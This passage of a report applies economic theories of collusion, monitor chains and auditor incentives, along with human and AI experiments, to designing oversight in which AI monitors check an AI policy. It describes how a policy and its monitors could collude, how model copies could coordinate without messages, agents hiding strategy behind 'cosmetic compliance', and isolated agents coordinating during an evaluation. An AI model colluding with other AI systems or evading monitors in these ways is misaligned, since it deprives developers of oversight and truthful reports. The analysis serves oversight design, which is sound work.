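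With shared-goal collusion, the effect of a secret wage depends on how strongly the monitor wants the violation to succeed. If the monitor values success at 0.5 in the earlier example, where the fixed wage was 4, the policy can offer it 0.5 less, so the fixed wage has to rise to 6. Under random wages, the designer can still pay half of the monitors nothing and raise the wages of the others by 2, which brings the average from 1.23 to about 2.23. Secrecy therefore still saves money if the monitor also cares about its own wage. Neither secrecy nor blurring helps against a monitor that would stay silent no matter what it stood to lose.

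Repeated dealings can undermine the poker game even between systems with separate goals. In the example, refusing the split is better than accepting it by at most £0.05m, because Ray keeps the prize as low as possible. Stapenhurst and Clausen acknowledge that a player who expects more opportunities for corruption may prefer a reputation for accepting deals. They suggest assigning auditors at random to avoid repeat encounters, but random assignment has the same weakness as rotating supervisors if the auditors are copies of one model.

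## Chains of monitors that check one another

A designer could have a second AI system check the monitor, instead of outbidding a bribe or keeping the colluders uncertain. But if the first monitor might collude, so might the second, which would then need its own monitor, and so on. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the same problem about guards set to watch wives. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) observes that nobody has an infinite supply of guards, so the regress seems to make enforcement impossible.

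Stopping the chain early does not help. Suppose there are three monitors and any check takes some effort. Nobody checks the third monitor, so it has no reason to look before it reports. Its report on the second monitor then does not depend on what the second did, so the second has no reason to look either, and neither does the first. Rahman's planted tests avoid this problem because the designer already knows the right answer, but they fail if the policy reveals to the monitor which violations are planted.

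### A circle of guards

Hurwicz suggests bending the chain into a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Three guards are then enough if being watched makes a guard honest. Hurwicz assumes this and does not derive it from what the guards want.

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, formally model a circle of monitors who check one another. Each member of a group first takes some action, such as contributing to a common cause. In the first audit round, each member may audit a neighbour's action. In each later round, members check whether their neighbours carried out the previous audit. The audits end with a fixed probability after every round, so nobody knows in advance which round will be the last.

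Suppose an audit lowers a member's payoff by 1, a punishment lowers it by 10, and skipping an audit raises the chance of punishment in the next round by 50 percentage points. A member who skips gains 1 but loses 5 on average if there is another round, so auditing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 20%. At 20%, the audits last 1.25 rounds on average once they have begun, and the punishment never has to increase.

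The auditors in this model can skip an audit, but they cannot lie about the result or take bribes to conceal it. Once the original action is over, audits and punishments only make the group worse off, so Levine and Modica find that members who can renegotiate freely will agree to cancel them. Because everyone expects this from the start, discipline fails. It survives only if meeting again is difficult enough, which would be hard to ensure among AI systems that share a communication channel or can each predict what the others will do.

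Levine and Modica have in mind groups that are themselves colluding, such as lobbies whose members would each prefer to let the others do the work. A policy and several monitors might collude against the designer in the same way, by checking one another in a circle and punishing any monitor that reports a violation.

In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) objects to Hurwicz's circle because each guard has indirect power over the guard who watches him. Guard 1 could ask guard 2 to overlook a theft and, in return, promise to be lenient with guard 3 if guard 3 is lenient with guard 2.

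### The bargain between neighbours

Strulovici therefore studies an infinite sequence of monitors, each new and with no power over its successor. Player 0, who corresponds to the policy, either commits a violation or does not. Monitor 1 can investigate at a cost of c. If there was a violation, an investigation uncovers it with probability λ.

Monitor 1 then either accuses the policy or ends the game by reporting that it found nothing. After an accusation, monitor 2 can investigate whether monitor 1 had any evidence. An accusation without evidence counts as wrongful even if the policy is guilty. Monitor 2 can accuse monitor 1 of accusing wrongfully, monitor 3 can then investigate monitor 2, and so on. Monitor n receives a reward R_n for accusing its predecessor and a punishment P_n if it is accused. The policy receives a punishment P if it is accused.

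A monitor that finds real evidence can offer to hide it in return for a payment. Suppose monitor n has found evidence against monitor n − 1, and let α be the chance that monitor n + 1 will wrongfully accuse monitor n if it makes the evidence public. The two neighbours then compare their total payoffs:

- If monitor n reports the evidence, it gains R_n − α × P_n on average and its neighbour loses P_{n−1}.
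- If monitor n hides the evidence, the game ends and neither gains or loses anything apart from the bribe, which only moves value between them.

They are better off with a deal whenever the total from reporting is negative. To prevent one, the designer needs

R_n ≥ P_{n−1} + α × P_n

The reward must therefore cover the neighbour's punishment plus the expected loss from a false accusation. This is the earlier condition for outbidding a bribe when bribes lose no value, with the false accusation added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neighbour would lose 10 and that monitor n has a 5% chance of a false accusation, from which it would lose 12. The reward must be at least 10.6. If it is only 9, reporting is worth 8.4 on average, and any bribe between 8.4 and 10 leaves both neighbours better off.

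Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra had already pointed out, in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, that an auditor bargaining over a bribe must consider that he might be caught and have to pay a bribe himself. Strulovici adds the possibility that monitors invent evidence, which is why the rewards grow.

### Why the rewards have no limit

Strulovici calls an equilibrium collusion-free if the rewards satisfy the condition above and neighbours make no deals. He proves that if investigations sometimes fail (λ < 1) and the rewards have an upper limit, no monitor ever investigates and reports truthfully in any collusion-free equilibrium. Allowing deals is no better for the designer, because when a reward is too small to prevent them, monitors sell all their real evidence and every public accusation is a lie.

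The proof starts from the assumption that monitor n sometimes investigates truthfully. Let β be the chance that the next monitor does the same, and δ the chance that the next monitor makes an accusation regardless of what it finds.

Monitor n could simply accuse its predecessor without looking. It would collect R_n for certain, and the next monitor would punish it with probability λβ + δ. To deter this, the designer needs

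R_n ≤ (λβ + δ) × P_n

Monitor n must also gain enough from investigating before it accuses to cover the cost c. Investigating protects it from an honest successor, and this protection is worth at most β × P_n, so β must be at least c/P_n. The next monitor must therefore sometimes investigate truthfully too, and by the same reasoning so must every monitor after it.

Since β and δ cannot add up to more than 1, the chance of punishment λβ + δ is at most 1 − (1 − λ)β. This is below 1 because even an honest successor sometimes misses the wrongdoing. The punishment P_n must therefore be larger than the reward R_n. To prevent a deal in the next round, the reward R_{n+1} must be at least as large as P_n, so each reward is larger than the last.

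It remains to show that the increases do not shrink away to nothing. If no reward exceeds a cap R̄, then no punishment P_n in this part of the chain exceeds it either, and β is at least c/R̄. Combining the inequalities gives

R_{n+1} ≥ G × R_n, where G = 1 / [1 − (1 − λ) × c/R̄]

G is a fixed number above 1, so the rewards eventually pass the cap, which is a contradiction.

If, for example, λ is 80% and c is one tenth of the cap, G is 1/0.98, so the rewards must grow by at least about 2% a round and double in about 35 rounds. The later rewards matter to the early monitors even though an actual case might never get that far. If some distant monitor will not investigate, the monitor before it has no reason to, and so on back to the first monitor.

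The result depends on investigations being costly and fallible. If c were 0 or λ were 1, G would be 1 and the rewards would not have to grow. Making careful reading easier for an AI monitor would not remove the need for growing rewards, because the theorem holds for any positive cost. The designer can set training rewards arbitrarily high, but the theorem still applies if their effect on the monitor's behaviour is limited.

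A corrupt second monitor can still be useful when monitors cannot invent evidence. In Mishra (2000), *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, an officer who catches an offender can take a bribe, and a second officer, who also takes bribes, may catch him doing it. If the offender's penalty is 10 and the first officer's reward for an honest report is 8, then without a second officer the two split the gain from silence with a bribe of 9. Now add a second officer who detects bribe-taking half the time. When caught, the first officer faces a penalty of 10 and pays the second officer 5 to avoid being reported, so he expects to lose 2.5 by taking a bribe. A deal with the offender would then leave him with less than the 8 he earns by reporting, so he reports. The second officer never reports anyone, but the first officer is deterred by the bribe he would have to pay him.

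### Checking the monitors that stay silent

In Strulovici's basic game, the case ends if a monitor accuses no one, so nobody checks whether the policy bribed that monitor to stay silent. Designers worry most about this kind of collusion. Strulovici sketches an extension in which the next monitor investigates whether or not the previous one made an accusation.

Let P^a be the punishment for a false accusation and P^d the punishment for staying silent after shirking or hiding evidence. Investigations expose these with probabilities λ^a and λ^d, and the next monitor investigates truthfully with probability β^a after an accusation and β^d after silence. Now let x be what a monitor gains by accusing its predecessor instead of staying silent, leaving aside the risk that an honest successor exposes it. The designer has to keep x between two limits:

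- To make the monitor report real evidence, x must be at least P_{n−1} − λ^d × β^d × P^d. The risk of punishment for silence does part of the work of the reward.
- To stop the monitor inventing evidence, x must be at most λ^a × β^a × P^a.

Both are possible only if

P_{n−1} ≤ λ^d × β^d × P^d + λ^a × β^a × P^a

If the two detection rates add up to less than 100%, at least one of the next punishments must be larger than the last. For example, if both rates are 45%, the larger of the next punishments must exceed the last by at least 11%. This happens every round, so the punishments grow without limit along some path.

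The inequality also gives a stricter bound for the basic game, where P^d is zero. At 80% detection, punishments in that game have to rise by at least 25% a round, so they more than double every four rounds. The theorem's proof gives a much looser bound of 2% because it drops the term for false accusations when it combines the conditions.

The extension does not cover a chain that detects both kinds of misconduct 80% of the time, since the rates then add up to 1.6. Constant punishments would satisfy the inequality if monitors investigated truthfully at least 62.5% of the time on average. That does not prove that honest monitoring would be stable, but it leaves room for a chain of skilled monitors that checks silence as well as accusations. Bribes that lose value would also help. In the basic game with 80% detection, if only 60% of a bribe's value reached the monitor, constant punishments would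 be possible when monitors investigated truthfully at least 75% of the time. (These last calculations apply Strulovici's inequalities to new numbers and do not appear in his paper.)

Checking silence also has a weakness, which Strulovici (2016) describes in *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* Each honest investigation that finds nothing lowers the probability that there was a violation. Suppose that probability starts at 50%, investigations detect 80% of violations, and the reward for a discovery is worth ten times the effort of investigating. After one clean investigation the probability is 17%, and a second investigation is still worth the effort. After two it is below 4%, so a third monitor's expected reward is only about 0.3 times the effort, and it would rather repeat that nothing was found than investigate. The designer then has to rely on punishing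 unjustified silence, which requires another monitor willing to investigate.

### Checking the work instead of the monitor

Each monitor could instead examine the policy's work independently and report publicly, without investigating the monitors before it. The designer then rewards each monitor according to how well its report agrees with later ones. Strulovici calls this decentralised structure immune to collusion. Bribing one monitor does not remove the evidence, so later monitors can still find it.

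Chains of monitors are weak because they depend on the supply of evidence, as Strulovici (2020) shows in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* His main example is a doping test with two blood samples, each held by a different laboratory. The first test uses up one sample. The laboratory with the second sample can then report whatever it likes, because nobody can contradict it. Its report is therefore not evidence about the athlete, so the first laboratory's result cannot be checked against it, and the first laboratory has no reason to run its test properly either.

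A larger supply of samples does not solve the problem if its limit is known. With 1,000 samples, the thousandth test would be worthless, which makes the 999th worthless, and so on back to the first. The prospect of running out is enough to stop the laboratories from ever running an honest test, so nothing is learned even though the samples never run out. Strulovici proves that this happens under every scheme of bounded rewards and punishments, as long as the investigators act one after another and do not care about the truth for its own sake.

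If the evidence does not decay, suitable payments can make investigators honest. A mathematical proof or a stored computer program, for example, remains available however many people check it. Suppose monitors examine a program in turn, each examination gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the program has a 50% chance of being flawed. The designer closes the case once one verdict has four more reports than the other. If every monitor looks and reports honestly, the case takes about 6.6 reports on average, and the verdict is wrong 0.4% of the time.

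Now suppose looking costs 1 and the designer pays a monitor 10 if the final verdict agrees with its report. If later monitors are honest, the first monitor agrees with the verdict about 80% of the time if it looks and 51% if it guesses, so it earns an average of about 7 by looking, after the cost, and 5.1 by guessing. This flat payment fails when one verdict leads by three, because the next monitor can agree without looking, close the case and collect 10 for certain. Strulovici's scheme avoids this by paying more for surprising reports. A monitor that contradicts a nearly settled verdict earns a large reward if the final verdict agrees with it and receives a mild punishment otherwise.

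Even with lasting evidence, honest reporting is only one equilibrium. If every monitor reports "no violation" without looking, four reports close the case and each monitor still collects its 10. Strulovici acknowledges this problem for monitors that report simultaneously, which can always settle on a fixed set of reports. Copies of one model could do so without exchanging messages or bribes, so a structure that withstands bribery between neighbours may still fail against this coordination.

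The evidence must also be genuine. Strulovici notes that any number of people can watch a video of a crime, but their conclusions are only as reliable as the video, which may be fake. If a policy keeps the only record of its own actions, a hundred honest monitors could all draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

### One trusted auditor at the end

A single investigator who is known to be truthful can stop the unravelling. In the doping example, if everyone believes that the second laboratory will test its sample honestly, the designer can pay the first laboratory for matching the second's result. Strulovici explains that a trusted investigator in round N gives the designer a standard for judging everyone in earlier rounds.

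Monitors can be deterred from lying even if the final auditor might be dishonest, but the rewards and punishments earlier in the chain have to be on the order of 1/p, where p is the probability that the auditor is honest. Suppose a monitor gains 1 from a false report that only an honest auditor would expose. If the auditor is certain to be honest, a loss slightly above 1 deters the lie. If the probability of honesty is only 10%, the loss has to be above 10.

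In a chain where each monitor investigates the one before it, a trusted auditor needs no reward to refuse a bribe, so the punishments have to grow for only a limited number of rounds. At the 25% rate from the basic game, the third AI monitor's punishment would have to be at least about twice the policy's, and the tenth's at least nine times, so a designer should keep the chain short.

An auditor can discipline the other monitors only if they believe it is honest. Strulovici points out that this belief works even when it is false, so a dishonest investigator whom everyone trusts can make the earlier investigators behave. A developer might build this belief by auditing AI monitors throughout training, so that they regularly experience the consequences of false reports. Auditing does not deter monitors that do not fear exposure, even if they believe the auditor is honest.

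Hurwicz believed that trustworthy guardians exist. He called them "intervenors", people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have the power to correct others. He also argued that a chain can end with people who have an interest in the outcome. Voters, for example, can dismiss officials who tolerate corrupt police, and they have a reason to because they rely on the police for protection. A developer that would suffer from the policy's violations is in a similar position. The earlier models already give the developer this role, since their audits rest on the assumption that someone reliable examines the work and that the designer acts on the result.

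## How people and AI agents collude in experiments

The models so far assume that colluders can coordinate, that penalties influence them, and that a monitor with no stake in a violation will stay silent only in return for something. Researchers have tested related ideas on human auditors, who had the monitor's job of reporting violations but worked for money, and on AI agents that set prices and had nothing to monitor.

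### Auditors who worked for the plants they inspected

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent its findings to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited a firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator withdraw its licence for false reports.

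Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these safeguards did little (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat some of the measurements. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, the auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the audits showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements did.

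A reading just below the limit looks plausible for any one plant, much as a colluding monitor has to give scores that an honest one might have given. But real pollution varies widely, so the reports looked suspicious together.

### A reform in four parts

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. The table describes each of the four changes and the remedy it resembles from the earlier models.

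| Change | How it worked | Similar remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use an auditor chosen at random | Rotating supervisors so that they cannot exchange favours with agents |
| Central payment | A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | A wage from the designer that a dishonest monitor could lose |
| Repeat measurements | The colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning | Random audits at an announced rate |
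| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the rest 52,500 | A reward for reports that the designer can verify |

The repeat measurements also resemble Rahman's planted tests, but Duflo and colleagues point out that pollution already varies randomly, so the regulator can just measure it again. An AI developer could also rely on rechecks if its policy committed violations often, but if violations were rare, rechecks would seldom find one and the developer would have to plant some.

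### How the auditors and the plants responded

The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year) and reported more pollution at plants in the reform than at the other plants they audited, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the whole change. Auditors still placed 39% of the plants in the reform just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

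The reform plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at the other plants. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, which drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. They argue that those readings were genuine.

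The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants risked the harshest penalties if their emissions were reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. This matches the deterrence formula, which predicts that a higher chance of detection stops a violation only if the penalty is large enough.

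The result also fits the solver-auditor game's prediction that changing the monitor's rewards changes the policy's behaviour. The plants changed their behaviour even though the reform changed only the auditors' incentives and left the penalties for pollution alone.

### Why the four parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the reform received the whole package, since the sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or share it with the plant, and still file a false report. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to take the measurements.

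Reported pollution at the reform plants fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The jump suggests that this pay made auditors more honest, but the comparison is not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time might have caused it. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors at plants outside the reform reported more accurately after a recheck.

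### Did the auditors need payment to stay silent?

The trial supports the economic models' assumption that a monitor with no stake in a violation wants something in return for hiding it. In the old system, auditors got the audit fee and the prospect of being hired again, so plants didn't need to bribe them secretly. Most of the false reports stopped when the auditors' income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

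The new reward for honesty was modest, with the most accurate auditors earning 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, about three-quarters of the old fee. A plant at risk of closure could probably have offered more, in which case Tirole's condition for outbidding a bribe would not have held. Most auditors may have reported honestly anyway because they feared losing their licence, because bribes were hard to arrange with a plant they had not chosen, or because they preferred honesty once it no longer lost them work. The trial's results do not distinguish between these explanations, and the last two might not apply to an AI monitor.

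The trial also does not test shared-goal collusion, since the auditors had no obvious reason to want pollution for its own sake. Its two years may have been too short for new forms of collusion to develop. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges doing the rechecks might eventually start colluding with the auditors, in which case the colleges would need checking too.

### Why price collusion is a different problem

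Much of the experimental work on collusion between AI agents concerns prices. When two sellers both charge more than they would under competition, each profits directly, and neither has to give a false report. If one undercuts the other, its rival can see it and respond in the next round.

A monitor gains from staying silent only if it is bribed or shares a goal with the agent it monitors. Staying silent once may be enough for the collusion to succeed, with no later round to punish a broken promise. Pricing experiments can therefore show that AI agents reach mutually beneficial outcomes without an agreement, but not whether one agent would lie to its developer to protect another.

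Two agents might charge high prices because neither has thought of charging less, so high prices alone don't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how the agents would react to a price cut. In a cartel, if one seller cut its price, the other would respond with cuts that made undercutting unprofitable.

### How pricing agents arrive at high prices

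*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) found that language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see the prices from the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. The agents could not exchange messages.

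Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Agents set higher prices when the prompt told them to avoid undermining profitability than when it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The researchers also returned some agents to an earlier round and replaced their notes with text about avoiding a price war. These agents then chose higher prices, which suggests that fear of retaliation was partly why prices were high.

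Garra repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Average prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) likewise concludes that a model may price competitively in one deployment and not in another, depending on factors such as its memory and how much it sees of its rivals' prices. If monitoring is similarly sensitive, a monitor that reports honestly under one prompt may not do so under another.

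Collusion also depends on the number and type of agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 22% higher with two patient language-model agents, 36% higher with three, 11% higher with four and 3% higher with five. A language-model agent paired with a Q-learning agent, a simpler program that learns prices by trial and error, did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds because the Q-learning agent could not recognize the pricing patterns the language model used to signal cooperation.

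This result somewhat supports choosing a monitor that differs from the policy, but two language models from different developers are much more alike than a language model and a Q-learning program. A monitor that recognises the violation needs no signal anyway, as in the batch of 1,000 tasks.

Keeping agents apart may not prevent coordination. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated during an evaluation. It is therefore risky to assume that colluders will lack a shared signal, as they did in the two-program example. But the finding doesn't show that a policy and monitor would coordinate perfectly, which the joint game assumes.

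### Three kinds of oversight

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez tested how pricing agents respond when a regulator intervenes during the game. Two agents set prices repeatedly under one of three kinds of oversight: passive logging, which only records what they do; one-shot revision, which gives an agent one chance to change its price; and a hard veto, which blocks the price. The most effective intervention varied across the three models they tested.

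| Model | Effect on prices | How the agent's notes treated the regulator's price cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The veto brought prices to the competitive level | As something the agent had discovered about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision took prices past the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Prices stayed above the competitive level under all three | As a wall to stay just under |

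Anto and Vazquez call the pattern in the last column the agent's "theory of the rule" and use it to explain why the models responded differently. An agent that prices just below any cap will keep its prices high if the cap is above the competitive level. An agent that cuts its prices further than the cap requires may charge less than the regulator wanted. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on the agents' notes, which may not show what determined the prices.

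In the study, the veto had an effect of −0.89 on an index of excess pricing, and revision had an effect of −0.46. A regulator who relied on these figures alone would choose the veto, even though revision worked better for DeepSeek-Chat V3. An AI developer may face a similar problem with audit rules and would have to test them again whenever it replaced the policy or monitor.

These results also make it harder to assume that colluders always maximise their payoffs. Game theory allows for different behaviour because a repeated pricing game can have many equilibria. But a designer who knew only the payoffs could not have predicted which intervention would suit which model.

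The agents' explanations did not reliably show how they interpreted the rule either. Anto and Vazquez compared each agent's private notes, its public justification for its price, and a structured flag it used to disclose its own conduct. The public justification sometimes left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, an omission the researchers call "cosmetic compliance". In other cases, the notes did not clearly reveal the strategy. The flag was the most informative of the three, but it was not reliable either. A designer who asks a monitor to justify its suspicion scores should expect the same difficulty.

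### Do penalties work on AI agents?

Garra compared a warning in the prompt with two stronger measures. One reduced an agent's profits by the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging, and the other added a third seller to the market. The warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. The expected damages brought them close to that level, and the extra seller had the strongest effect. Garra calls this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single model.

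The damages, which Garra based on economist Joseph Harrington's model of human cartels, grew with the size of the overcharge. In that model, such damages lower the price the cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine alone does not change it. The same distinction could matter in AI monitoring, because a fixed penalty gives a policy no incentive to commit a less harmful violation instead of a more harmful one.

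Idowu and colleagues cite another experiment, in which Q-learning agents received a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased, and large penalties almost eliminated it.

Both experiments suggest that AI agents respond to penalties, as the models assume. But the penalties were automatic, so neither experiment included a monitor that could respond by auditing less, as the auditor can in the solver-auditor game. The experiments also don't show how an agent would respond to a small chance of a severe penalty, which a designer with few audits has to rely on.

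### Penalising agents that can be copied or changed

Idowu and colleagues propose three kinds of sanctions for AI agents. A developer could lower an agent's reward during training, including for the earlier steps that led to the collusion. It could remove the agent's access to tools, memory or communication channels. Or it could exclude the agent from some tasks, temporarily or permanently.

One obstacle is attribution. Investigators can often trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but finding which part of an AI system or its training produced a collusive outcome is much harder. The designer often can't tell whether a monitor missed something deliberately or by mistake. Penalising both the policy and the monitor may therefore punish an honest monitor, while penalising only the policy leaves a colluding monitor unpunished.

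Another obstacle is that developers can easily copy, retrain or slightly alter an agent. Idowu and colleagues warn that someone could change 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and release it as a new one with a clean record. Even without such evasion, routine updates could weaken deterrence. In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the designer had to audit 10% of tasks. If there is a 50% chance that the developer will replace the policy before the penalty takes effect, the expected loss falls to 4.5 and the required audit rate rises to 18%. This assumes that the policy's choices do not depend on what happens to its successor.

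### A race to confess

Competition authorities use leniency programmes to make cartel members distrust one another. The first member to confess and provide evidence escapes some or all of its punishment. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents a similar deal, with the largest benefit for the earliest report. In the following illustration, the policy and the monitor have hidden a violation and each gains 5 if both stay silent. The first to report it receives 6, and the other loses 10. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. The policy's payoff comes first in the table.

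| | Monitor stays silent | Monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy stays silent | 5, 5 | −10, 6 |
| Policy reports | 6, −10 | −2, −2 |

Each does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so the collusion breaks down. As in the poker game, this depends on the two having separate goals and choosing separately. A pair that cares only about its combined payoff does better by staying silent, because silence yields a total of 10 and any report yields −4. Copies that expect each other to make the same choice also do better by staying silent, because each gets 5 if both are silent and −2 if both report.

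Idowu and colleagues warn that if the reward is too generous, agents could take turns colluding and reporting each other. If the penalty in the example were only 4, the pair would gain a net 2 from each staged report, even if they had no real violation to hide. With the penalty of 10, they would lose 4.

Colluders might also retaliate against an agent that reports. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal to address this among pricing agents, in which a regulator guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others cut theirs in response. In theory, every seller then wants to cut first, so prices return to the competitive level and the regulator never has to pay. A monitor that faces threats from the policy might need similar protection.

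Like other rewards for reporting, leniency can encourage false accusations, and checking them may take a lot of work. A human whistleblower can hand over emails or other documents, whereas an AI agent may offer only a summary or a claim about probabilities. A large number of false reports could use up the audit budget.

Idowu and colleagues have not tested these proposals, and they note that some AI agents may collude without representing their actions as collusion. Even a large reward would not lead such an agent to confess, because it would not know it had anything to confess. Random audits of the work could still find the violation, because they do not require either system to recognise or admit it.
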